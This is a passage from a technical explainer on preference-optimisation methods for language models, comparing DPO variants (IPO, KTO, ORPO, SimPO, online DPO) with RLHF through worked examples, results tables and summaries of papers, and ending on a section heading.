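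The paper claims that DPO is at least as effective as PPO-based RLHF. The evidence comes mainly from the first two tasks, which compare DPO with only one or a few PPO setups for each kind of reward. It is much stronger evidence that DPO can produce good results with little compute than that PPO is the weaker method.

### IPO: a different link function

DPO has no natural stopping point when every comparison of two answers favors the same one. Azar and colleagues traced this to the *link function*, which converts the probability that people prefer an answer into the quantity that training maximizes. RLHF and DPO use the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), where q is that probability. Raising q from 99% to 99.6% then counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. A preference of 100% corresponds to an infinite reward, so no KL penalty can restrain the policy.

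Unanimous data are common because most datasets contain only one judgement of each pair. Even with three randomly chosen judges, an answer that 80% of people prefer will be the unanimous choice 51% of the time. Standard RLHF has some protection because developers usually stop the reward model from fitting its data perfectly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses q itself as the link function. This leads to a squared loss with a fixed target:

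L_IPO = (log [π(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_chosen|x)] − log [π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)] − 1/(2β))²

Once the gap passes 1/(2β), the loss rises again and training pulls the two answers back together. The table shows the best gap between A and D for each method at β = 1, if people compare only those two answers:

| Share of people who prefer A | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
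| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 |

The same β therefore restrains IPO much more than DPO, and developers have to tune it separately for each.

Azar and colleagues tested the two losses on toy problems with three possible answers. When one answer won all its comparisons, DPO pushed its probability to 1 at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. The experiments confirmed the theory but involved no language models. Stopping training early, as developers usually do, also limits how far DPO moves from the reference policy.

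### KTO: single labels instead of pairs

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but chatbot users usually see one answer and give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for such single labels. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

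Let s = log(π/π_ref) for the labeled answer, and let z be the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. With default weights, the loss is

good answer: L_KTO = 1 − σ(β(s − z))

bad answer: L_KTO = 1 − σ(β(z − s))

Here z is the reference point. If a model raises s for good answers through a broad change that also affects many other answers, z rises too and the loss barely falls. To reduce the loss much, the model has to learn what distinguishes the good answers. Computing z exactly would require slow sampling, so the researchers estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt.

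KTO also differs from DPO in how it treats labels that strongly contradict the implicit reward. DPO gives such a pair nearly the maximum weight, whereas KTO nearly ignores the example. This protects KTO from mistaken labels, but it also means KTO learns little from examples that are correctly labeled but difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend KTO for single labels and for noisy or contradictory preferences, and expect DPO to do better on clean pairs.

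The KTO paper compares KTO with DPO on models from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. After SFT, KTO performed about as well as DPO at every size. Without SFT, the DPO models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while the 13- and 30-billion-parameter KTO models did about as well as with SFT. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, KTO still matched DPO when the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and gave the remaining ones more weight.

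The largest difference was on GSM8K, a math benchmark. Starting from the SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, DPO raised the score from 39.0% to 40.0% and KTO raised it to 53.5%. KTO still reached 50.0% when it used only one answer from each pair. Pairing was therefore not essential in these tests, although the researchers had to derive most of their good and bad labels from paired data.

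### ORPO and SimPO: no reference model

Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) in 2024 to combine SFT and preference training in a single stage. If p̄ is the answer's average probability per token (the exponential of its average log-probability), the loss is

L_ORPO = −log p̄_chosen − λ log σ(log [p̄_chosen / (1 − p̄_chosen)] − log [p̄_rejected / (1 − p̄_rejected)])

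The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens. The second term, weighted by λ, compares the odds of the chosen and rejected answers. ORPO can start from a pretrained model, but Meng and colleagues got better results starting it from an SFT model, which is also where they started the other methods.

SimPO drops the reference model for a different reason. DPO's loss rewards improvement over the reference model, but the trained model writes answers using only its own probabilities. In the DPO example above, the implicit reward puts A ahead of D by 1 after a single step, yet the model is still more likely to write D. In practice, Meng and colleagues found that among training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half had a lower average log-probability for the chosen answer than for the rejected one.

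SimPO therefore uses the average log-probability per token, p, as the reward:

L_SimPO = −log σ(β(p_chosen − p_rejected) − γ)

If A and D are each ten tokens long, with β = 2 and a margin γ of 1, the loss on A over D starts at 1.52. Under DPO it would start at 0.69, as it does for every pair. Most of the difference comes from the margin, which alone would raise the starting loss to 1.31. The rest comes from D being four times as likely as A, which doesn't affect DPO's starting loss.

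In one setup, SimPO ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory. DPO can achieve most of the memory saving too if developers compute the reference model's probabilities before training.

Meng and colleagues tuned each method for the AlpacaEval 2 comparison in the last section, where SimPO scored highest. IPO, KTO and ORPO all scored below standard DPO:

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO | ORPO |
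|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT only | 15.1% | 11.8% | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 20.3% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT only | 18.2% | 14.4% | 14.2% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 35.6% | 33.1% | 28.5% |

KTO's ranking here seems to contradict its own paper. The first row uses nearly the same SFT model and preference data as the GSM8K test that KTO clearly won, so the different results probably come mostly from the tests and training settings. Neither result therefore shows which loss is better in general.

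### Online and iterative DPO: fresh samples

All the variants so far can use a fixed dataset. As the policy changes, its typical answers become less like the ones in the pairs, and the comparisons tell it less about its current mistakes. Online DPO keeps the same loss but replaces the data as training goes on:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Have a reward model, an AI judge or people pick the best and worst.
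3. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss, then repeat with the updated model.

Iterative DPO does this in a few large rounds, often using the latest model as the new reference. If the starting model in the running example samples D, C, D and A, the pair is A over D, and the earlier table shows the update. RAFT would train on A from the same four samples and discard the rest.

Using fresh samples loses some of DPO's simplicity, because training again involves generating answers and, unless someone else judges them, a reward model. Meng and colleagues used a halfway version for their Instruct models. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the best and worst according to a small ranking model, and trained on this dataset once. Choosing the pairs with a stronger reward model improved the results significantly. With that reward model and SimPO, Google's Gemma 2 9B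 rose from 51.1% to 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2.

Developers also choose pairs with a clear winner. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta discarded pairs of similar quality when it used DPO for Llama 3. For Qwen2, Alibaba sampled answers from the current model and used a reward model to pick the most and least preferred. In the paper's own tests on translation and summarization, adding near-ties made DPO's results worse but kept the model closer to the reference model. When people are evenly split between two answers, the best implicit reward gap is zero, so these pairs limit how far training moves the model.

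Online sampling can also change what a loss optimizes. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that ordinary IPO maximizes how often the policy's answers beat those of a fixed model. The online version instead compares the policy's own answers with each other. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that this version is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method that treats preference learning as a game between policies and seeks an equilibrium.

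### Which versions researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Standard DPO is still in use. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (August 2026) leaves the loss unchanged and studies which pairs to train on and in what proportions. It also lists six newer preference methods for reasoning, most from 2025 and 2026, some of which sample on-policy.

Recent papers also use three of the variants. *MDPO* (2025) calls SimPO one of the most popular preference methods and builds on it for mathematical reasoning. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it one token at a time. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a version of IPO for safety training because its bounded preferences can't overwhelm the KL penalty, as DPO's unbounded implicit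 reward can. The August 2026 paper mentions ORPO only as earlier work. These research projects are weak evidence of which losses the largest developers use in their products.

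## When DPO and RLHF produce different models

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, but developers who apply both to the same comparisons often get different models. The derivation of that shared optimum is correct, but it relies on conditions that real training only partly meets.

### What the equivalence requires

The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. This assumption matters least here because, as Azar and colleagues showed, DPO and RLHF can have the same optimum without it.

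Coverage matters more. Suppose many people compare A with D in the running example, and nobody compares anything else. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when A is about five times as likely as D (0.25 × e³ = 5.02). Every policy with that ratio has the same loss:

| A | B | C | D | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

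The first row is the RLHF optimum, but the DPO loss doesn't favor it over the third. Enough comparisons of A with B, B with C and C with D would determine the whole policy, even without comparing the other pairs, because they link every answer to the rest. A real prompt has far too many possible answers for that, and many datasets contain only one pair per prompt. Zeng and colleagues point out that even the formula for the best RLHF policy assumes that we know all the available answers.

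RLHF starts from the same incomplete comparisons, so its reward model has to extrapolate to score B and C. During training, the policy samples B and C, and the algorithm scores them and applies a KL penalty. Standard DPO never samples B or C, so their probabilities change only as a side effect of training on A and D.

Finally, the policy has to be flexible enough to represent the optimum, and training has to reach it. Unlike the policy in the example, a real network may be unable to raise the probability of one answer without also raising that of another.

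### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the probability of A drops from 0.10 to 0.05 and that of D from 0.40 to 0.0025. The gap is then log 0.5 − log 0.00625 = 4.38, and the loss on A over D is 0.012, compared with 0.049 at the RLHF optimum. The new policy has the lower loss, although it gives the best answer half as often as before.

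About 0.45 of the probability has to go elsewhere. If it all goes to C, the expected reward is 0.30. If it goes to a fifth answer as bad as D, the expected reward is −0.15, which is lower than before training.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. Others had noticed that chosen answers often lose probability during DPO, and had blamed limited model capacity, long answers or the earlier SFT stage. To rule out most of these explanations, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words and then applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt, repeating this ten times for each pair of words.

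| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word, before and at its lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

Some of the lost probability went to harmless variants, such as the same word in lower case. But when the two words had similar meanings, much of it often went to words with the opposite meaning. Training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". This also happened without the SFT stage, and with IPO in place of DPO.

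The cause lies in how a network produces logits. It represents the text so far as a vector, and each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training on one pair moves the text's vector toward the chosen token's and away from the rejected token's, so every token's logit changes in proportion to

w_token · (w_chosen − w_rejected)

As a simple example, suppose each token's vector is a single number: −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is −1 − (−2) = 1, and a step of size 1 changes the logits by −1, −2 and +1. If the three words started with probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, they end with 0.21, 0.01 and 0.78. "No" has gained on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has gained far more because the step moved the model away from what the two negative words have in common.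 In real training the token vectors change too, which works against this effect but doesn't always prevent it.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the network's internal vectors. If H₊ is the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and H₋ the sum over the rejected one, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

They sorted two preference datasets by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. In the main tests, training on higher-scoring groups always reduced the probability of the chosen answers more, while training on low-scoring groups increased it. The number of edits separating the two texts in a pair, an earlier proposed measure, did not predict the effect.

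Displacement is most harmful in safety training. Razin and colleagues had instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set. They marked refusals as better than compliance and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. Both models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

This training was meant only to make the models refuse, but it made them refuse less often. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of similar refusals, and compliant answers became more likely. In RLHF, the policy would have started to sample those compliant answers, and a competent reward model would have given them low scores.

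Adding an SFT term on the chosen answer prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. A third remedy was to use a different set of answers from many models, which people had labeled. These gave more distinct pairs, and displacement did not occur.

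Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction tuning, where DPO has a good record and many answers are about equally acceptable. Displacement is more worrying when a dataset pairs nearly identical answers and the main alternative to both is something the model must not say. Sampling both answers from a model that already behaves well tends to produce such a dataset.

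### Answers that no pair contains

Displacement is one way for probability to move to answers outside the data. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that DPO has less protection against this than PPO. They prove that every policy RLHF could produce from a set of comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot produce some of the policies that minimize the DPO loss.

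The second half of the proof uses an example with three answers. The reference model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the first two and zero to the third. The only comparison favors the first answer over the second. DPO can minimize its loss with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, since the loss doesn't depend on the third answer. RLHF can't reach this policy, because it multiplies each reference probability by a factor, which leaves the third answer's probability at zero.

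The difference in this example disappears for language models, because they give every possible answer at least a tiny probability. If a policy minimizes the DPO loss, its implicit reward can serve as a reward model that fits the comparisons equally well, and the policy is the RLHF optimum for that reward model. In principle, then, RLHF can go just as wrong if the reward model wildly overrates an answer that was not in its training data. How wrong either method goes in practice depends on how badly the trained networks misjudge such answers.

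Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers, leaving many prompt-answer pairs out of the data. DPO raised the probability of one omitted answer from 0.11 to 0.23, although nothing in the data favored it. The separate reward model also scored some omitted answers too highly, but PPO sampled those answers and applied the KL penalty to them, which kept them rare. PPO found the best policy.

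They then used real preference data on safety and helpfulness, and DPO did better when they reduced the mismatch between the model's own answers and those in the dataset. PPO beat DPO on all their dialogue and coding tasks, which they attribute partly to careful tuning, including large batches and normalized advantages. They also let the reference model slowly follow the policy during training. This means PPO no longer optimizes quite the same objective as DPO, so some of its lead may come from a change that the equivalence between the two methods doesn't cover.

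### Which method does better on preference data

Two other comparisons from 2024 also favored online training or PPO. In one, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models trained on a fixed set of pairs were better at picking the stronger of two answers, but worse at writing answers, than models trained on their own samples. Neither a different loss function nor a larger policy closed the gap.

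Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI found a smaller difference between the algorithms. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% on math and 1.2% in general domains, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. This gives developers with limited budgets a reason to spend on data first.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gap between a model's ability to judge answers and its ability to write them over the course of training. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with GPT-5.2 comparing each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model it started from. As DPO moved the model further from the reference model, it kept getting better at predicting human choices on held-out pairs, but its win rate against the SFT model rose at first and then fell.

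A developer who watched only accuracy on held-out pairs would therefore have trained for too long. Those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so accuracy on them measures how well the model ranks answers of that kind. The model's own answers can still be poor even when this accuracy is high, especially once they no longer resemble the ones in the dataset.

He and colleagues also measured how well the implicit reward ranked pairs of answers from the model being trained. It agreed with GPT-5.2 on 60.3% of pairs early in training and 54.6% at the end, not far above chance. Some disagreement is unavoidable because two answers from the same model are often about equally good. Still, this low agreement helps explain how a policy can fit human comparisons better but write worse answers.

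With RLHF using GRPO, the reward model's score and the win rate rose together over the range that He and colleagues tested. But at low KL divergence from the reference model, before DPO's decline began, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at the same divergence. The researchers suggest that learning directly from human labels helps while the policy is close to the data, but that feedback on the model's current answers becomes more valuable further away, even from an imperfect reward model.

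Their final results, after tuning each method, show no consistent winner. The table gives win rates against the SFT model. The second column adjusts for answer length, and the third uses a different starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, uses other samples as its baseline instead of a value model.

| Method | Helpful and Harmless | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 |
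|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 68.7% | 65.8% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% | 69.3% | not tested |
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.8% | not tested |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 70.6% | 63.2% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 73.3% | 62.6% |

On UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 pairs covering many kinds of instruction, all three reinforcement learning methods beat DPO. On HelpSteer3, DPO beat both of the reinforcement learning methods tested. Most gaps in the first column are within about two standard deviations across repeated runs. DPO also used much less compute, taking 18.7 GPU-hours on UltraFeedback, compared with 30.6 for GRPO and 58.1 for PPO, including reward model training.

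These results don't fit Xu and colleagues' finding that PPO always wins. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since Xu and colleagues included competitive programming, where a plausible but wrong answer gets no credit. Tuning is another likely cause. PPO has many settings, and its scores in the first column varied by about 3 percentage points from run to run. Together, the results suggest that reinforcement learning can do better than offline DPO, but may not on every dataset.

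Online DPO produced nearly the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as the reinforcement learning methods. He et al. argue on theoretical grounds that if online DPO compares enough of the policy's own samples, its pairs cover everything the policy might generate, and its objective becomes the RLHF objective. It therefore shares RLHF's weakness. When they trained with weaker regularization, the online methods drifted so far from the reference model that their implicit rewards matched people's choices less than half the time.

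The paper's own method, Ultra-DPO, combines the two sources of feedback. It keeps the DPO loss on human pairs and adds a small reinforcement learning term on the model's own samples, with the implicit reward as the score. It reached a win rate of 87.8% on the first dataset, but raising the weight on the reinforcement learning term from 0.03 to 0.10 made the win rate collapse to 2.2%.

### When the reference model prefers the worse answer

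Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate the problem in the reference model. Their theorem holds that the two methods optimize the same objective only if, for every pair in the data,

log [π_ref(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)] > −[r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)] / β

This is the condition for the RLHF optimum to give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. If the reference model strongly favors the rejected answer and β is large, the KL penalty outweighs the reward and the condition fails. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO then differs from RLHF because it optimizes for improvement over the reference model instead of agreement with people.

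The running example can test this. For A and D, the left side is log(0.10/0.40) = −1.39 and the rewards differ by 3, so the condition fails once β exceeds about 2.16. At β = 4, the RLHF optimum is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| RLHF optimum at β = 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

RLHF itself now prefers D, the worst answer, to A, the best. According to the theorem, DPO should end up somewhere else.

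Suppose many people compare all the pairs and choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. About 95% then prefer A to D. The DPO loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is 3 higher than D's. At β = 4, their log-ratios must differ by 0.75, so the probability of A divided by that of D must be 0.25 × e^0.75 = 0.53. The RLHF optimum has the same ratio, and the other pairs match too. With full coverage, DPO therefore reaches the same policy as RLHF even though the condition fails.

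The theorem's proof gets a different result because its two halves treat the data differently. One half shows that the methods agree when the condition holds, using the true preference probabilities, in which people sometimes choose the worse answer. The other half shows that they disagree when the condition fails, but it treats the chosen answer as the winner every time, so widening the gap beyond the RLHF optimum always lowers the loss.

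But with unanimous labels, this is true whether or not the condition holds. The condition holds at β = 1, yet widening the gap in implicit reward from 3 to 4 still lowers the loss on a unanimous preference for A, from 0.049 to 0.018. With the 95-to-5 split, the same change raises the average loss from 0.191 to 0.208. DPO and RLHF differ here because the data is one-sided, a problem Azar and colleagues had already described.

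Yang and colleagues concede in their appendix that DPO's algebra holds whichever answer the optimal policy prefers, and that RLHF also ends up favoring the worse answer. The theorem does identify when the objective DPO and RLHF share gives a bad result. If the reference model strongly prefers bad answers, a developer needs a smaller β or a better reference model, and switching from DPO to RLHF with the same settings won't help.

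Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs break the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure probably reflects length more than bad preferences, because longer answers usually have lower probabilities, however good they are. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward differences averaged only 0.02, so length effects could easily outweigh the reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.02 would mean that people choose the better answer 50.5% of the time, so the rewards don't seem to have been on the scale that the condition requires.

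The practical experiments are more persuasive. Yang and colleagues deliberately spoiled the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the dataset, then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was between 15.5% and 17.2%. Their alternative, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss, scored between 24.3% and 27.6%. With the ordinary reference model, CPO led by much less, 26.6% to 25.1%. A margin seems to help DPO recover from a bad starting point. But none of these experiments included RLHF, so they can't show that it would have done better.

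### Why a separate reward model can help

Online methods sometimes beat offline DPO even when their reward model is trained on exactly the same human comparisons. This is still puzzling, because training a reward model on those comparisons can't add information about people's preferences.

Swamy and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2025. On many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than producing one, so a network can learn to judge well from fewer examples than it would need to learn to write well. RLHF first learns such a judge, then searches only for policies that score well under it. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but correspond to no simple standard of quality. Both methods start from the same information, but RLHF makes better use of it by ruling out unlikely explanations of the data.

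If people prefer summaries that mention a report's main finding, a reward model only has to learn to recognize that finding in a summary. A DPO policy has to learn this preference by adjusting the probabilities it assigns to particular sentences, and it may instead learn to favor phrases that happened to appear in the preferred summaries. If Swamy and colleagues are right, the advantage of a separate reward model should shrink on tasks where writing a good answer is as easy as recognizing one.

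Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained a "golden" reward model, treated its scores as the truth and used it to relabel Anthropic's data. They then compared offline DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO on Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Both methods, and the reward model that iterative DPO used, started from the same SFT model and the same preference pairs.

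Iterative DPO won at both sizes. The separate reward model estimated the true preference probabilities better than DPO's implicit reward did, and was more accurate on newly generated answers. Zhang and colleagues accept that training a model on its own answers probably helps too, but argue that earlier researchers, including Tang and colleagues, overlooked the quality of the reward model.

However, this setting favors a separate reward model because the simulated preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and come from a similar network. With real human labels on prompts from the same source, He and colleagues saw no such advantage for online DPO.

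If much of the benefit comes from the reward model, a developer might get it without sampling new answers. Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O, trains a separate preference model on the offline pairs and uses its estimates as soft labels for DPO. If m is the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, the loss for a pair has the form

L = −q · log σ(m) − (1 − q) · log σ(−m)

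With q = 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss. DP3O sets q between the human label and the preference model's estimate, so a poor estimate does less harm. If q is 0.95 for A over D, the loss is lowest at a finite gap, which isn't true with a single human label. The preference model can estimate this probability because it was trained on many similar pairs, while one label is a single draw from a 95-to-5 split.

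In Zhang and colleagues' tests on chat and other tasks, DP3O beat existing offline methods and performed about as well as iterative DPO in roughly 42% less training time. The preference model can be a different language model from the policy. It then also adds knowledge from its own pretraining, so the puzzle about information no longer applies. Soft labels address overconfidence in the pairs a developer already has, but they provide no feedback on answers outside those pairs, so a policy that moves far from its data still needs fresh samples.

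## One update rule for all six approaches

A single training step has much the same form in all six approaches, even though DPO and RLHF can produce different models from the same comparisons. Each step gives weights to some answers, then makes those with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. The approaches differ in where the answers come from and how they set the weights.

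### The common formula

At each step, the model's parameters move in the direction

average over (x, y) of w(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that raises the log-probability of answer y fastest, and w is the weight. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives a formula of this kind. It divides each method into a data source that supplies the answers, a reward function that evaluates them, and an algorithm that turns the evaluation into a weight. It derives the weights for SFT, rejection sampling fine-tuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO, and describes all five as direct or simplified reinforcement learning.

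The result is less deep than that description suggests, because the chain rule gives any loss built from the log-probabilities of answers a gradient of this form. The weight on an answer is how fast the loss falls as that answer's log-probability rises. *DeepSeekMath* leaves out RRHF, but RRHF's weights follow from its loss in the same way. The formula makes the methods' weights easy to compare, but it doesn't show that the methods are equivalent.

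### Weights on the four answers

Suppose each answer from the running example is available once and the policy still equals the reference model. The weights in the first step are:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, with A as the demonstration | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIMA, with A as the demonstration | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RAFT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, with a baseline of 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
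| GRPO | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| DPO on A over D, β = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| RRHF, ten-token answers | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

PPO's baseline is the starting model's expected reward, which is 0, so its weights equal the rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward of 0.5 and divides by the standard deviation of 1.12. In RRHF, the SFT term gives A a weight of 1. Each of the six wrongly ordered pairs then adds 0.1 to the better answer's weight and subtracts 0.1 from the worse one's, because RRHF divides by the length of ten tokens. *DeepSeekMath* divides by length for every method, but the table does so only for RRHF.

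Only the signs and ratios within a row matter, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

The first three rows are identical. LIMA differs from other instruction tuning in how carefully people choose A, and RAFT differs from SFT only in that the model writes A itself. Dong and colleagues describe RRHF, like RAFT, as fine-tuning on a high-reward subset of collected answers, but with answers from more varied sources. This description explains the weight of 1 on A but omits RRHF's ranking term, which produces all the other weights in its row.

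The source of the answers also works as a hidden second weight. The table supplies each answer once, but when PPO samples from the starting model, D appears four times as often as A. RAFT with K = 4 keeps A for 34% of prompts, B for 42%, C for 21% and D for 3%. Averaged over many samples, one step of size 1 changes the logits as follows:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.40 |
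| RAFT, K = 4 | +0.24 | +0.22 | −0.09 | −0.37 |

RAFT never uses a negative weight, yet its average first step is close to PPO's. D becomes less likely because it makes up 40% of the model's answers but only 3% of the ones RAFT keeps. The two steps are this close only for some values of K, and a larger K would favor A more strongly. The example still shows that a method can make bad answers less likely by leaving them out of training. Experiments are needed to tell whether explicit negative weights add anything in real models.

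### Splitting the weight into parts

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the update as a product of four terms:

mask · (1/π_denominator) · advantage · ∇π

The mask is 1 for tokens included in the update and 0 for tokens excluded from it, such as those PPO clips. The advantage measures how good the answer is. The last term, ∇π, is the gradient of the probability rather than the log-probability. Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, the weight in the earlier formula is mask · advantage · π/π_denominator.

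In SFT, the denominator is the current policy, so the ratio and the weight are both 1. In PPO and GRPO, it is the version of the policy that generated the answer. Lv and colleagues call the denominator the "reference policy", but it is usually not the frozen reference model.

Some methods apply reinforcement learning to demonstrations and set the denominator to 1, because nobody knows how likely the demonstrator was to write each answer. The weight therefore shrinks as the model's probability of giving the answer falls. If we treat each answer as one token, a demonstration of A starts with a weight of 0.10 instead of 1. The model therefore learns least from the demonstrations it was least likely to produce.

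The researchers derive their formula from a single objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for differing from the demonstrators. Its gradient is a reinforcement learning update plus an SFT update. SFT on A is then equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π(A) for A and zero for the other answers. A initially makes up a tenth of the samples, so its reward starts at 10 and its average weight is 1. When A's probability reaches 0.5, the reward has fallen to 2.

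They conclude that SFT and reinforcement learning can share one loss "without intrinsic conflict". The algebra is right, but adding two objectives doesn't remove conflicts between them. If a person demonstrates D, the SFT term raises its probability while the reward term lowers it, and the model ends up with a compromise. Zhao and colleagues list this kind of interference among the ways combined training fails, because large supervised updates can overwrite finer improvements from reinforcement learning.

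### The six approaches side by side

The table describes the standard version of each approach, with PPO as the algorithm for RLHF.

| | Instruction tuning | LIMA | RLHF | RAFT | RRHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Training stage that uses the SFT loss | Finding about data | Pipeline | Loop | Loss | Loss |
| Source of answers | People, old datasets or other models | Mostly web users and the researchers | The current model | The current model, in batches | The starting model, other models or people | Usually the SFT model or other models |
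| Judge | Whoever selects the demonstrations | Website votes, filters and the researchers | Reward model | Reward model | Reward model, people or another AI model | People or an AI judge |
| Form of signal | Example | Example | Score | Best of K | Ranking | Pair |
| Use of bad answers | None | None | Lowers their probability | None | Ranks them below better ones | Lowers them relative to the chosen answer |
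| Restraint on drift | None in the loss | None in the loss | KL penalty and clipping | Optional KL penalty | None beyond the SFT term | Reference model in the loss |
| Models in memory | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 at a time | 1 | 2, or 1 with stored reference probabilities |
| Sampling during training | No | No | Yes | Yes, between rounds of fine-tuning | No | No |

The first two columns are nearly the same because LIMA isn't a separate algorithm. A developer could also apply LIMA's lesson about careful selection to the prompts for RLHF or the pairs for DPO.

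RAFT can load one model at a time because it samples, scores and fine-tunes in separate steps. In PPO, the KL penalty directly changes the weights in the update rule, but in RAFT it only affects which answer ranks highest, and that answer still gets a weight of 1.

The table simplifies DPO's judge. People decide only the signs of the weights in a pair, and the policy's own implicit reward sets their size.

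The reward model in RLHF and RAFT scores new answers that no person has judged, while in DPO and the first two approaches every answer in the training data has its own judgement.

### Sorting by who wrote the answers

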